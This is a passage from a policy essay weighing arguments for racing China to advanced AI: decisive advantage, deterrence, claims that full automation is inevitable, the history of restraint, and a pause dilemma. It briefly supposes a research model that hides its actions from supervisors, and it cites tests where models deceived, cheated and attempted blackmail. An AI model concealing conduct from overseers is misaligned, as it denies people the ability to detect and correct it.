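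The case for an early advantage is stronger in hacking, which needs no factories. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Building such a model first is a real advantage, but Firefox's experience suggests that the advantage shrinks once defenders have a similar model and fix the weaknesses it finds.

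Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. Iraq had none, but China has enough to destroy many American cities. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that could track the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that could find and sabotage nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Amodei adds cyberattacks on launch-detection satellites and attempts to manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

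An attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because one surviving submarine could kill millions. It would also have to build and test much of this equipment while its rival watched. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year would have a strong reason to attack before then, and Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous".

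Wang himself helped develop this objection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, for example by hacking or bombing its data centers. The paper argues that they will act because superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power. This is hard to reconcile with the advertisement Wang had bought two months earlier, since a country that announces it is racing for permanent superiority gives its rivals a strong reason to stop it.

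### Why the camp fears a Chinese lead

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, police officers can look away, and generals can stage a coup. Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this limit. A ruler could program robot soldiers and police to obey him alone, and have AI assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Amodei has similar fears about drones and surveillance. He also fears propaganda that adapts to one person over several years, and an AI strategist that advises the ruler, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

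The evidence that China's government would use AI for repression is strong, because it already does. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. There is less evidence about what the government would do abroad. Aschenbrenner says he does not know its intentions and argues from its record, including its threats to take Taiwan.

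*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in *Current Affairs*, criticizes Amodei for focusing on whether a government is authoritarian, which concerns how it treats its own people. The article argues that other countries should ask whether the government is aggressive, and that a democracy can be aggressive too. Amodei could reply that repression matters even if the government never attacks another country. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines several powers with equally good AI, none able to defeat the others, each ruling a population that can no longer overthrow it.

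But an American victory would not necessarily free anyone from the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner describes. He proposes that once the United States has clearly won, it should promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs if they accept limits on dangerous AI. Such a deal could protect Taiwan and the United States while leaving the Communist Party free to build that dictatorship. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could restrict such abuses, but doing so inside China would presumably require pressure close to force.

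### How a lead could pay for safety

People can believe both that AI may be catastrophic and that America should hurry if they think a lead makes AI development safer. Anthropic argues that a close race gives companies more incentive to skip tests and release models early, and makes governments more reluctant to regulate. A country well ahead can give up some of its lead when it finds a problem, which Aschenbrenner calls cashing in the lead.

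Suppose an American developer has trained a model that can do most of its research, and tests show that the model sometimes hides what it is doing from its supervisors. A Chinese developer will have an equally capable model in six months. The American company stops using the model and spends a month finding out when the deception occurs. It then spends two months retraining the model and another month testing it again, and gives outside experts a month to examine the result. The company finishes with one month of its lead left. These durations are invented, but work of this kind takes months.

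With a two-week lead, the company could block the behavior its tests had caught, add some monitoring and run the same tests again. It would have no time to retrain the model, or to find out whether the model had stopped deceiving people or had only become better at it. If the company waited longer, it would fall behind a rival that might have run no such tests.

Even the six-month lead in the example may be too short. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might need to delay that long at a critical moment, which would use up the whole lead. He thinks a two-month lead leaves no margin, and contrasts it with a two-year lead. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

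The race-to-win camp wants to use the same lead for two conflicting purposes. It needs a large lead to gain military superiority, but it also needs to use part of that lead to delay for safety work. Each month of delay brings the rival a month closer, at the time when a month matters most. A country can do both only if its lead is larger than either purpose alone requires.

A lead over China also doesn't protect a company from competitors at home. An American company six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival may be only two weeks ahead of another company in San Francisco, and it will face the same pressure to skip the retraining. Amodei would address this with common rules for companies in democratic countries. Without such rules, companies racing one another decide how to use the country's lead. He complained in the same essay that policymakers had rejected most of what Anthropic proposed,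 including export controls and modest regulation.

The United States could also get ahead by withholding chips to slow China down, rather than by developing AI faster. This would gain the same lead without bringing the dangerous stage sooner and leaving less time to prepare. Amodei prefers this method, and says it would give democracies a "buffer", meaning time to build AI more carefully. The safety argument therefore supports having a lead much better than it supports acceleration.

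Both men expect a lead to end in some kind of settlement. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its opponents were better off joining than holding out. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

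Aschenbrenner supports his version with the history of nuclear weapons, saying that the United States used its lead to create an international system against their spread. The dates do not fit this account well. America was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its plan for international control failed during those years. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also had the bomb. Washington negotiated the treaty with Moscow, by then a rival of comparable strength. The treaty is evidence that adversaries can agree to restrain a dangerous technology, but not that one of them has to win first.

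In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political alliances. A secure lead depends on political choices about laboratory security and export controls, but the American government has not secured the laboratories as Aschenbrenner expected and has loosened some of the controls.

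### Two meanings of winning

Aschenbrenner uses "winning" to mean reaching superintelligence first, but officials in the Trump administration usually mean something else. Sacks said America wins if the world runs on American technology instead of China's. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, recommends fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers and more exports. One of the plan's aims, as quoted by Anthropic, is "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and software that companies sell together.

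Each meaning leads to different policies. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage sees selling an advanced chip to China as giving away part of the American lead. Someone who thinks in terms of market share may see the same sale as keeping a customer from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. There is also no point at which a loss of market share becomes permanent, because companies can win customers back.

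People who want America to supply the world's AI often reject the belief that AI is very dangerous. If imminent AGI is a "distraction," as Krishnan remarked, there is no reason to fear a decisive advantage or to set aside time for safety, and the case for American AI becomes an ordinary argument for industrial policy. That argument may be a good one, since countries that depend on American chips and models will find it costly to switch. The *Action Plan* does not fit this description perfectly, because it also recommends research into controlling AI systems and stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports.

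Amodei dismisses the commercial meaning of winning. He writes that selling China chips in order to spread American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison is fair if the chips will help build something as powerful as he expects. If AI turns out to be more like mobile phone networks, his opponents have the better policy, so the dispute over chips is largely about how powerful AI will become.

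It is also unclear how American the technology is. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, points out that even the United States depends on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. He would judge countries by their control of "choke points", the parts of the supply chain that others cannot do without.

Anthropic combines the two meanings. Its *2028* paper describes a contest on four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability. The company warns that calling this contest a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line. But it also describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity", after which China might be unable to catch up. If there is no finish line, a country that falls behind can recover, so it has less reason to accept serious danger to be first.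 Politicians who say that America can't have safety rules because it must win the race should therefore say which race they mean, since losing some sales would do much less harm than losing a war.

### Why most technologies were never races

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that countries did not win or lose a race for electricity. Thomas Edison grew rich, but America did not come to rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in the same way. Alexander considers the atomic bomb different because a country either had one or did not, and no slightly worse version destroys half a city. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI instead of none.

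Alexander allows one exception, in which AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a country six months behind could be centuries behind by the next morning. In that case, it would matter who came first. But a developer could hardly check a system that rewrote itself many times in one night, so the main question would be whether anybody could control it. He concludes that people cannot consistently dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is a normal technology and also refuse to delay on the grounds that AI is a race.

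This is a good answer to officials who ridicule the fear of catastrophe while warning that defeat would be irreversible. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who believes in rapid self-improvement and takes alignment seriously. Alexander says everyone he knows who expects such a sudden takeoff also expects disaster, but Aschenbrenner expects a slightly slower one, over months or a few years, and thinks people could keep control. Many levels of advantage are possible between the stealth bomber and an overnight transformation, including the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

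Alexander also wrote before GPT-5, when he doubted that AI could improve itself quickly because chips were so often the bottleneck. AI now does much more of AI research, which weakens his argument. But chips are still a bottleneck, and as long as they are, a rival is more likely to trail by some months than to fall hopelessly behind. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, is skeptical of a decisive strategic advantage for similar reasons. In his annual letter for 2025, he argued that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones and that China has its own advantages, such as plentiful electricity.

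Alexander adds that who won might matter little, even after an overnight transformation. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared revolt, and that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no such fear and more than enough wealth to share. This is too hopeful, because governments also persecute people out of ideology, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have no need to listen to objections.

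### Would an American winner be safe?

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to Amodei's alliance in *The AGI Entente Delusion* because an American lead would help nobody if the United States lost control of what it built. He argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because developers would be racing toward a system that nobody yet knows how to control. Some supporters of the race concede part of this. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI but accepts that any winner would still face existential risks.

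Amodei thinks the odds of keeping control of powerful AI are good if people act carefully, and he rejects the theory that it will inevitably seek power. He also calls the opposite belief mistaken, citing tests in which models have deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail. The case for America building it first depends heavily on those odds. The case is strong if a careful American developer would be much more likely to keep control than a careless Chinese one. If both would probably fail, an American lead would mostly determine where the failure began.

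Owners can misuse an AI that obeys them. Supporters of the race fear a Chinese lead because machines will carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, but American machines could do the same. Amodei recognizes this and worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He wants to prohibit democratic governments from using mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also calls for courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons.

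His critics reply that his company is already arming the government he proposes to restrain. Current Affairs accuses him of handing terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude runs on classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software immigration agents use to track down migrants. The site accepts that this does not fundamentally breach Amodei's own limits, but suggests that his products could strengthen autocracy at home. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would prefer an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only choices.

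Aschenbrenner trusts the American Constitution, while admitting that whoever holds superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition with it. American courts and elections are much better safeguards than anything in China. But if America gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would be the only safeguards, because no foreign country could resist an American government that ignored them. Congress would have to set limits before any president held such an advantage, because afterward it might be unable to enforce them.

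## The claim that full automation will come whatever anyone decides

Many accelerationists doubt that people can influence how AI develops. If they can't, debating limits on it would be pointless. Historians call this view technological determinism, the idea that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. It suits both camps because, if nobody can stop AI, techno-optimists need not answer the case for stopping it, and the race-to-win camp need only ask who will build it first.

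The most direct recent defense of the claim that full automation is inevitable is *The future of AI is already written* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a startup whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", and they conclude that machines will eventually do almost every job.

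### Mechanize's argument

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same thing independently at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found how to make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. AI seems to follow the same pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

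These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Americans would still have had telephones. They are much weaker evidence about what a whole society can refuse, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The examples also include only inventions that succeeded, and a technology that everyone declined to develop would leave no rival patents to compare.

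The computing power for GPT-4 also depended on decisions. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors promised a billion dollars and expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That estimate is a guess, and he has a commercial interest, since his company builds AI to assist individual people. But it is hard to argue that investors would have spent as much on AI by 2022 if nobody had taken these early risks.

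The founders' other historical evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities with straight streets, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in the octopus and its relatives.

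Drago answers with the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, but they never made carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago replies that handcarts would still have saved labor, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. He also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for almost two thousand years. He agrees that the wheel was the better solution, but the example shows that a society can know of a better solution and not use it.

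Neither side's examples refute the other's, because they concern different spans of time. Over ten thousand years, farming societies grew more alike. But when the Spanish met the Aztecs, they had steel, guns and ocean-going ships that the Aztecs lacked. An "order" of invention that allows gaps of centuries is little help in predicting the next twenty years.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained this difference in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He separates the claim that technology develops by its own momentum from the claim that technology shapes society. Mechanize's founders assert both, since they also think certain social structures must emerge at certain stages. Dafoe argues that determinism is more accurate at larger scales. Historians who study one invention find accidents and choices everywhere, but a pattern appears over centuries and across many societies. He attributes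 the pattern to military and economic competition. A country that declines a useful weapon or machine may lose wars or markets to one that adopts it, until mostly adopters are left. This is a better argument than the tech tree because it explains why people would build something they don't want. It also implies that people have more freedom where competition is mild or where competitors can bind one another.

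Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize next consider technologies that people did hold back. They accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could supply electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many countries built them. They conclude that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

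They think AI would offer such advantages if it replaced workers, but not if it only assisted them. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be there and can clean only one room at a time. A company that builds a robot to do the whole job can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. A machine could in principle do any task, so they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them in nearly every occupation once AI is good enough.

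Chess supports this claim up to a point. For some years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today a human partner adds little or nothing. Yet people still pay to watch human champions, even though a phone can play better. That demand doesn't extend to work such as cleaning, but patients, pupils and defendants may care whether a person is dealing with them.

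Drago thinks assistants could compete with automated systems for longer because they have more customers, so their makers will learn faster and cut prices, as solar panel makers did. This is doubtful as a long-term defense, because a company that watches millions of people work with its assistant also collects much of what it needs to replace them.

Law is a stronger obstacle to full automation than consumer taste. Factory owners once found children cheaper than adults, and a single owner who refused to hire them risked losing business. Laws against child labor removed that pressure by applying to every owner in the country. A government could likewise reserve certain decisions for people. Foreign competitors might not adopt the same limits, so this part of Mechanize's argument depends on rivalry between countries.

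### Capitalism and physics as driving forces

Before Mechanize, accelerationists had offered two broader reasons for thinking the process unstoppable. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, attributes it to capitalism. In a passage that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted, he contrasts two kinds of feedback. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by turning off the heating when the room gets warm. With the opposite kind of feedback, each change causes more of the same change. Land thinks capitalism works this second way when nothing compensates for it. Trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and the process gets faster.

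He also expects politicians to react too late. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes his prediction that people will "completely inevitably" treat the process as a problem and call for action. He writes that accelerationism can only answer, "You're finally saying that now?"

The feedback is real, since AI companies spend their revenue on chips to train better models, which bring in more revenue. But a process that feeds itself can still stop when it runs short of something it needs. Land doesn't measure how fast capitalism accelerates or how strong a restriction would have to be to slow it. Governments are not always late, either. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China the month before ChatGPT appeared. Land could also fit any result to his theory by calling a law that works a temporary drag and treating one that fails as confirmation.

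The other reason is the e/acc founders' thermodynamic argument, which rests on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation". Beff and Bayeslord, who also draw on Land, take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. They say that life captures and converts energy in this way, intelligent life does it better, and a technological civilization does it best.

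England's theory starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it runs backward:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the process gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forward as backward. A ball rolling across a table slows down because friction turns its motion into heat. The heat almost never becomes motion again and pushes the ball back.

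Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this result to compare two different outcomes, A and B, that a collection of particles could reach from the same starting point. In simplified notation, their equation is:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. S grows with the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. R reflects the particles' chance of returning to where they began, which is higher when there are few barriers in either direction. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, relative to temperature, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies. If S and R are equal for both outcomes, the particles are more likely to reach the one whose formation reliably gives off more heat, a tendency called dissipative adaptation.

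The e/acc argument uses Ψ and ignores the other terms, which are rarely equal in real systems. R is especially hard to find. Perunov and colleagues admit that calculating the chance of reversal requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, at which point a physicist might as well simulate the whole system. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) adds that a path can be much likelier than its own reversal without being likelier than other paths. England also applied his ideas to self-replicating organisms. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) gives the result as a maximum growth rate that rises with the heat released, so releasing more heat allows faster growth but does not cause it.

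The theory also applies only to matter that receives energy from outside while losing heat to its surroundings, such as a pond in sunlight. It doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, makes this objection and tests the theory on simple cases. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as soil with a tree on it. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth and has no life. Anyone who wanted to maximize entropy would throw matter into a black hole, which creates far more entropy than any civilization could by living on that matter.

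A reader of the post objected that these cases were chosen to fail, and that the balance might favor organized structures in some smaller systems. That may be true, and it would be interesting chemistry, but it would not predict what happens to the economy. England himself wrote in 2015 that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

Even if a law of this kind were correct, that would not make the outcome good. For most of history a large share of children died before the age of five, and few people think doctors were wrong to try to prevent those deaths.

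### What happened when people held a technology back

Mechanize's rule, that restraint works only where a substitute exists, can be compared with the record.

| Technology | Who or what held it back | For how long | Main cost | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and building costs, in some countries | Few new American orders since the late 1970s | More pollution from coal and gas | None; other countries built reactors openly |
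| Nuclear weapons | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances and sanctions | Since 1970 | Inspections and promises to defend allies | Secret programs in Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Human cloning | National laws and scientists' own rules | Since the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | A lost option for some infertile people | Claims of cloned babies, never proven |
| Biological weapons | President Nixon in 1969, then a treaty in force from 1975 | More than 50 years | Small for countries with other weapons | A very large secret Soviet program |
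| Strong encryption | American export limits | From the Cold War until about 2000 | Weaker security for foreign customers | Copies spread online from 1991 |
| Supersonic airliners | Congress, noise rules and fuel costs | American ban over land from 1973; no service anywhere since 2003 | Longer flights | None |

Supersonic airliners fit the rule well, because passengers could take a slower and cheaper jet. Encryption supports Mechanize's argument as the opposite case, since nothing else could protect messages as well. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Barnett and colleagues write that Washington's efforts collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decode messages, but the limits on exporting encryption were decades old. To comply with those limits, companies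 built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it on many websites.

Nuclear weapons are Mechanize's most important example, and the record is more mixed than the founders suggest. Nobody prevented their invention, and two countries built tens of thousands of them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. For decades, Germany, Japan and South Korea have had the money and skill to build their own but have not, largely because the United States promises to defend them. Mechanize's founders could reasonably call that promise a substitute for the bomb, but that would mean diplomats can create a substitute when no technical one exists, which leaves far more room for choice than the founders'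 stream metaphor implies.

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union then signed a treaty banning them, which provided for no inspections, and secretly kept tens of thousands of people working on them. The United States had therefore given up a weapon that its main rival evidently thought valuable, though it kept its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The case also shows the risk of relying on a promise that nobody can check.

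Barnett and colleagues find cloning the hardest case. They reply that a cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. This is fair, and AI would certainly bring an advantage sooner. Drago objects more generally that their position is impossible to disprove, because they can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and too small if people refuse it. To make the position testable, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance how large and how quick an advantage makes refusal impossible.

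Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gathered many more cases in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). They include geoengineering and human genetic modification, which could benefit the countries that pursued them but which most have barely tried, often with no treaty against them. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist after he edited the genes of two babies in 2018. Grace also lists vaccines against strep A. American regulators barred human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figure the infection kills half a million people a year.

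Her list cannot show how often restraint fails, because she was looking for cases where it worked. Mechanize's examples have the opposite bias. But her cases do show that restraint can last for decades, even when it is probably a mistake. Techno-optimists usually accept this about technologies other than AI. In his manifesto, Andreessen regrets that America never built the thousand nuclear plants Nixon wanted, a complaint that assumes societies can hold a technology back.

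Physical bottlenecks help explain why some restrictions held better than others. Making fuel for a nuclear bomb takes large plants that inspectors can find, whereas anyone could copy PGP for nothing. Training a frontier AI model likewise takes many advanced chips in a few huge buildings, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once a company releases it. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling which models developers train than of controlling copies after release.

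### Arrival, date and form

People who call full automation inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, that nobody can change when it does, or that nobody can change its form and safeguards. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

The prediction that full automation will arrive eventually has the most support. If machines can do all human work cheaply, many companies and countries will want them, and a ban would have to hold everywhere for as long as people knew how to build them. But this argument assumes that such machines are possible. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish a strong belief that AI is certain to transform society from a weak belief that it probably will. They attribute the weak version to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it depend on continued progress and on superintelligence being feasible. Someone who holds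 the strong version must be sure that machines can be truly intelligent, that history follows a steady pattern over long periods and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini think this certainty has more in common with faith than with science.

Fisher and Severini's history of such predictions is a good reason for modesty. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had studied the growth of coal production, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Doubters have also been wrong. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that growth always levels off, estimated that internet use would settle at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now about 92 percent. Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so each new advance takes more researchers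 than the last. AI may supply those researchers. It has improved quickly since the two scholars wrote, which makes eventual automation more likely, but this supports only the weak version of the claim.

The claim about the date is false, and Mechanize's founders do not really defend it. They concede that barriers can delay technologies, and some have been delayed for decades. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of technological determinism, but it takes up the founders' image of the stream and points out that some water has stayed frozen in glaciers for a million years. A delay of even twenty years would determine whether many people now alive ever saw full automation.

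*Water Above the Ocean* also compares how countries became independent of Britain. The empire was too expensive to last, so they would all have left eventually. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while in India, independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who knew only that the empire would end could not have predicted which of these would happen.

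Technologies vary in the same way. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Most of the world's reactors use ordinary water for cooling, partly because the American navy chose that design for submarines. Governments kept nuclear weapons but fitted many of them with coded locks. Drago adds solar power, which governments subsidized for years as an alternative to coal, until it could compete on price.

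Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that details differ. They note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, but treat these as variations on a single invention. That is reasonable for writing, but with AI the details include who owns the systems, how carefully their makers test them and whether people can still correct them. Two countries could automate the same jobs with equally capable machines but differ in whether anyone could switch them off. The phrase "in roughly the same way" leaves out the details that people worried about AI want to change.

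### Hastening the inevitable

Barnett and colleagues finish by inviting software engineers to join them and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. Drago compares them to Karl Marx, who wrote a pamphlet to bring about a workers' revolution he called a law of history, and to John Calvin, who preached constantly to convert people while teaching that God had already chosen who would be saved. Drago calls Mechanize's position "technocalvinism".

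Mechanize's founders can believe that full automation is inevitable and still try to speed it up, just as a doctor who is sure a patient will recover may prescribe something to shorten the illness. They think people can affect only the timing, and that sooner is better because automation will bring cures and abundance.

Their answer is consistent, but it makes inevitability irrelevant to the case for speed. That case now depends on whether sooner is better, which they assert in a short passage at the end without weighing the risks. If people can bring the date forward, they can also push it back, so those who think a later arrival would be safer have the same reason to act. The e/acc founders Beff and Bayeslord have a similar difficulty, because they want to help the universe's tendency along and stop others from slowing it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks that people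 who fall out of an airplane don't choose whether to obey gravity. A tendency that a regulator can slow is clearly much weaker than gravity.

The founders also write that if they do not start this revolution, others will. For an engineer deciding whether to take a job at Mechanize, this argument is self-defeating. Joining speeds up automation only if others would not do the same work just as soon, and in that case declining slows it. Drago suspects that the founders stress inevitability because they need recruits, and notes that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher more than a billion dollars. Companies do not pay that much for people they can easily replace. One engineer's refusal would usually make little difference, but automation would slow if many of the best engineers refused.

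People are still responsible for what they do, even if the outcome is inevitable. Everyone dies eventually, but killing someone is still a crime. *Water Above the Ocean* does not favor America stopping alone and accepts that delay will lead to deaths, but it objects to developers who act as "innocent agents of gravity". Going faster leaves society less time to prepare, so the paper holds that those who choose to do so should argue openly that the gain is worth it.

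Fisher and Severini, who wrote nine months before Mechanize's founders, worry more about how the belief affects competitors. If companies and governments are convinced that somebody will soon build AGI, each has a reason to spend heavily to be first, and their spending brings AGI closer. A bank can fail in a similar way when customers who expect it to fail rush to withdraw their money. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

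Investors would probably put a lot of money into AI even if nobody thought it inevitable, because it already sells. The comparison with a bank run is also less comforting than it looks, because even a customer who knows the bank is sound has to withdraw their money if everyone else does. Governments solved that problem by guaranteeing deposits, not by telling customers to stay calm. A company or country that stops believing in inevitability faces the same problem until it has some assurance about what its rivals will do.

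## The claim that if America slows down, China will not

The race-to-win camp thinks no country can be sure that its rivals would also stop building advanced AI. Even if nothing in physics or history forces anyone to build it, the camp argues, China would carry on and take the lead if the United States stopped. Chinese officials can fear the same about the United States. On this view, AI is unstoppable in practice because neither country will stop without trusting the other to do so, even if both would rather stop.

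Vice President JD Vance raised this worry in Rome in May 2025, in a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (listed by Metacast as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and wondered what would follow if America paused: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #117* that Vance had talked about reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China can end with AI killing everyone. Vance sounded less hesitant on Glenn Beck's radio show, where, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he said that America was ahead and that its dominance in AI was critical for military defense.

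A unilateral pause, in which one country or company slows down while its rivals do not, differs from a coordinated pause, in which rivals slow down together and have some means of checking that each does. If China would ignore an American pause, that is a good reason for America not to pause alone, but it is not an objection to a coordinated pause, in which China would also slow down. To reject both, Vance would have to show that China would refuse an agreement or cheat on it, but he only asked whether China would stop.

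People so often confuse a joint slowdown with a unilateral one that Scott Alexander wrote a comic dialogue about it, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter suggests that the American and Chinese governments slow the training of new models together, while people in both countries keep using existing ones. The opponent complains about unilateral pauses and warns that China will race ahead.

A unilateral slowdown might also slow China a little. Chinese developers learn from American research and, according to Anthropic, copy American models, so they would have less new work to draw on. But this would hold them back only once they had closed most of the American lead.

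### When each side should race

Game theorists describe choices like this with a table of payoffs, numbers that rate how good each outcome is for each side. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses such a table to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. The same is true of the invented numbers below, where America's payoff comes first.

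| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| America races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

A country gets 10 if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and 0 if its rival dominates it. If both hold back, neither dominates and each gets 7. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5 on average, minus 1 for the cost and danger of hurrying, which leaves 4.

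Suppose America expects China to hold back. Racing gives America 10 and restraint gives it 7, so it races. If America expects China to race, racing gives it 4 and restraint gives it 0, so it still races. China reasons the same way, so both end up with 4, although they could have had 7 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worthless because each side does better by breaking it, whatever the other does.

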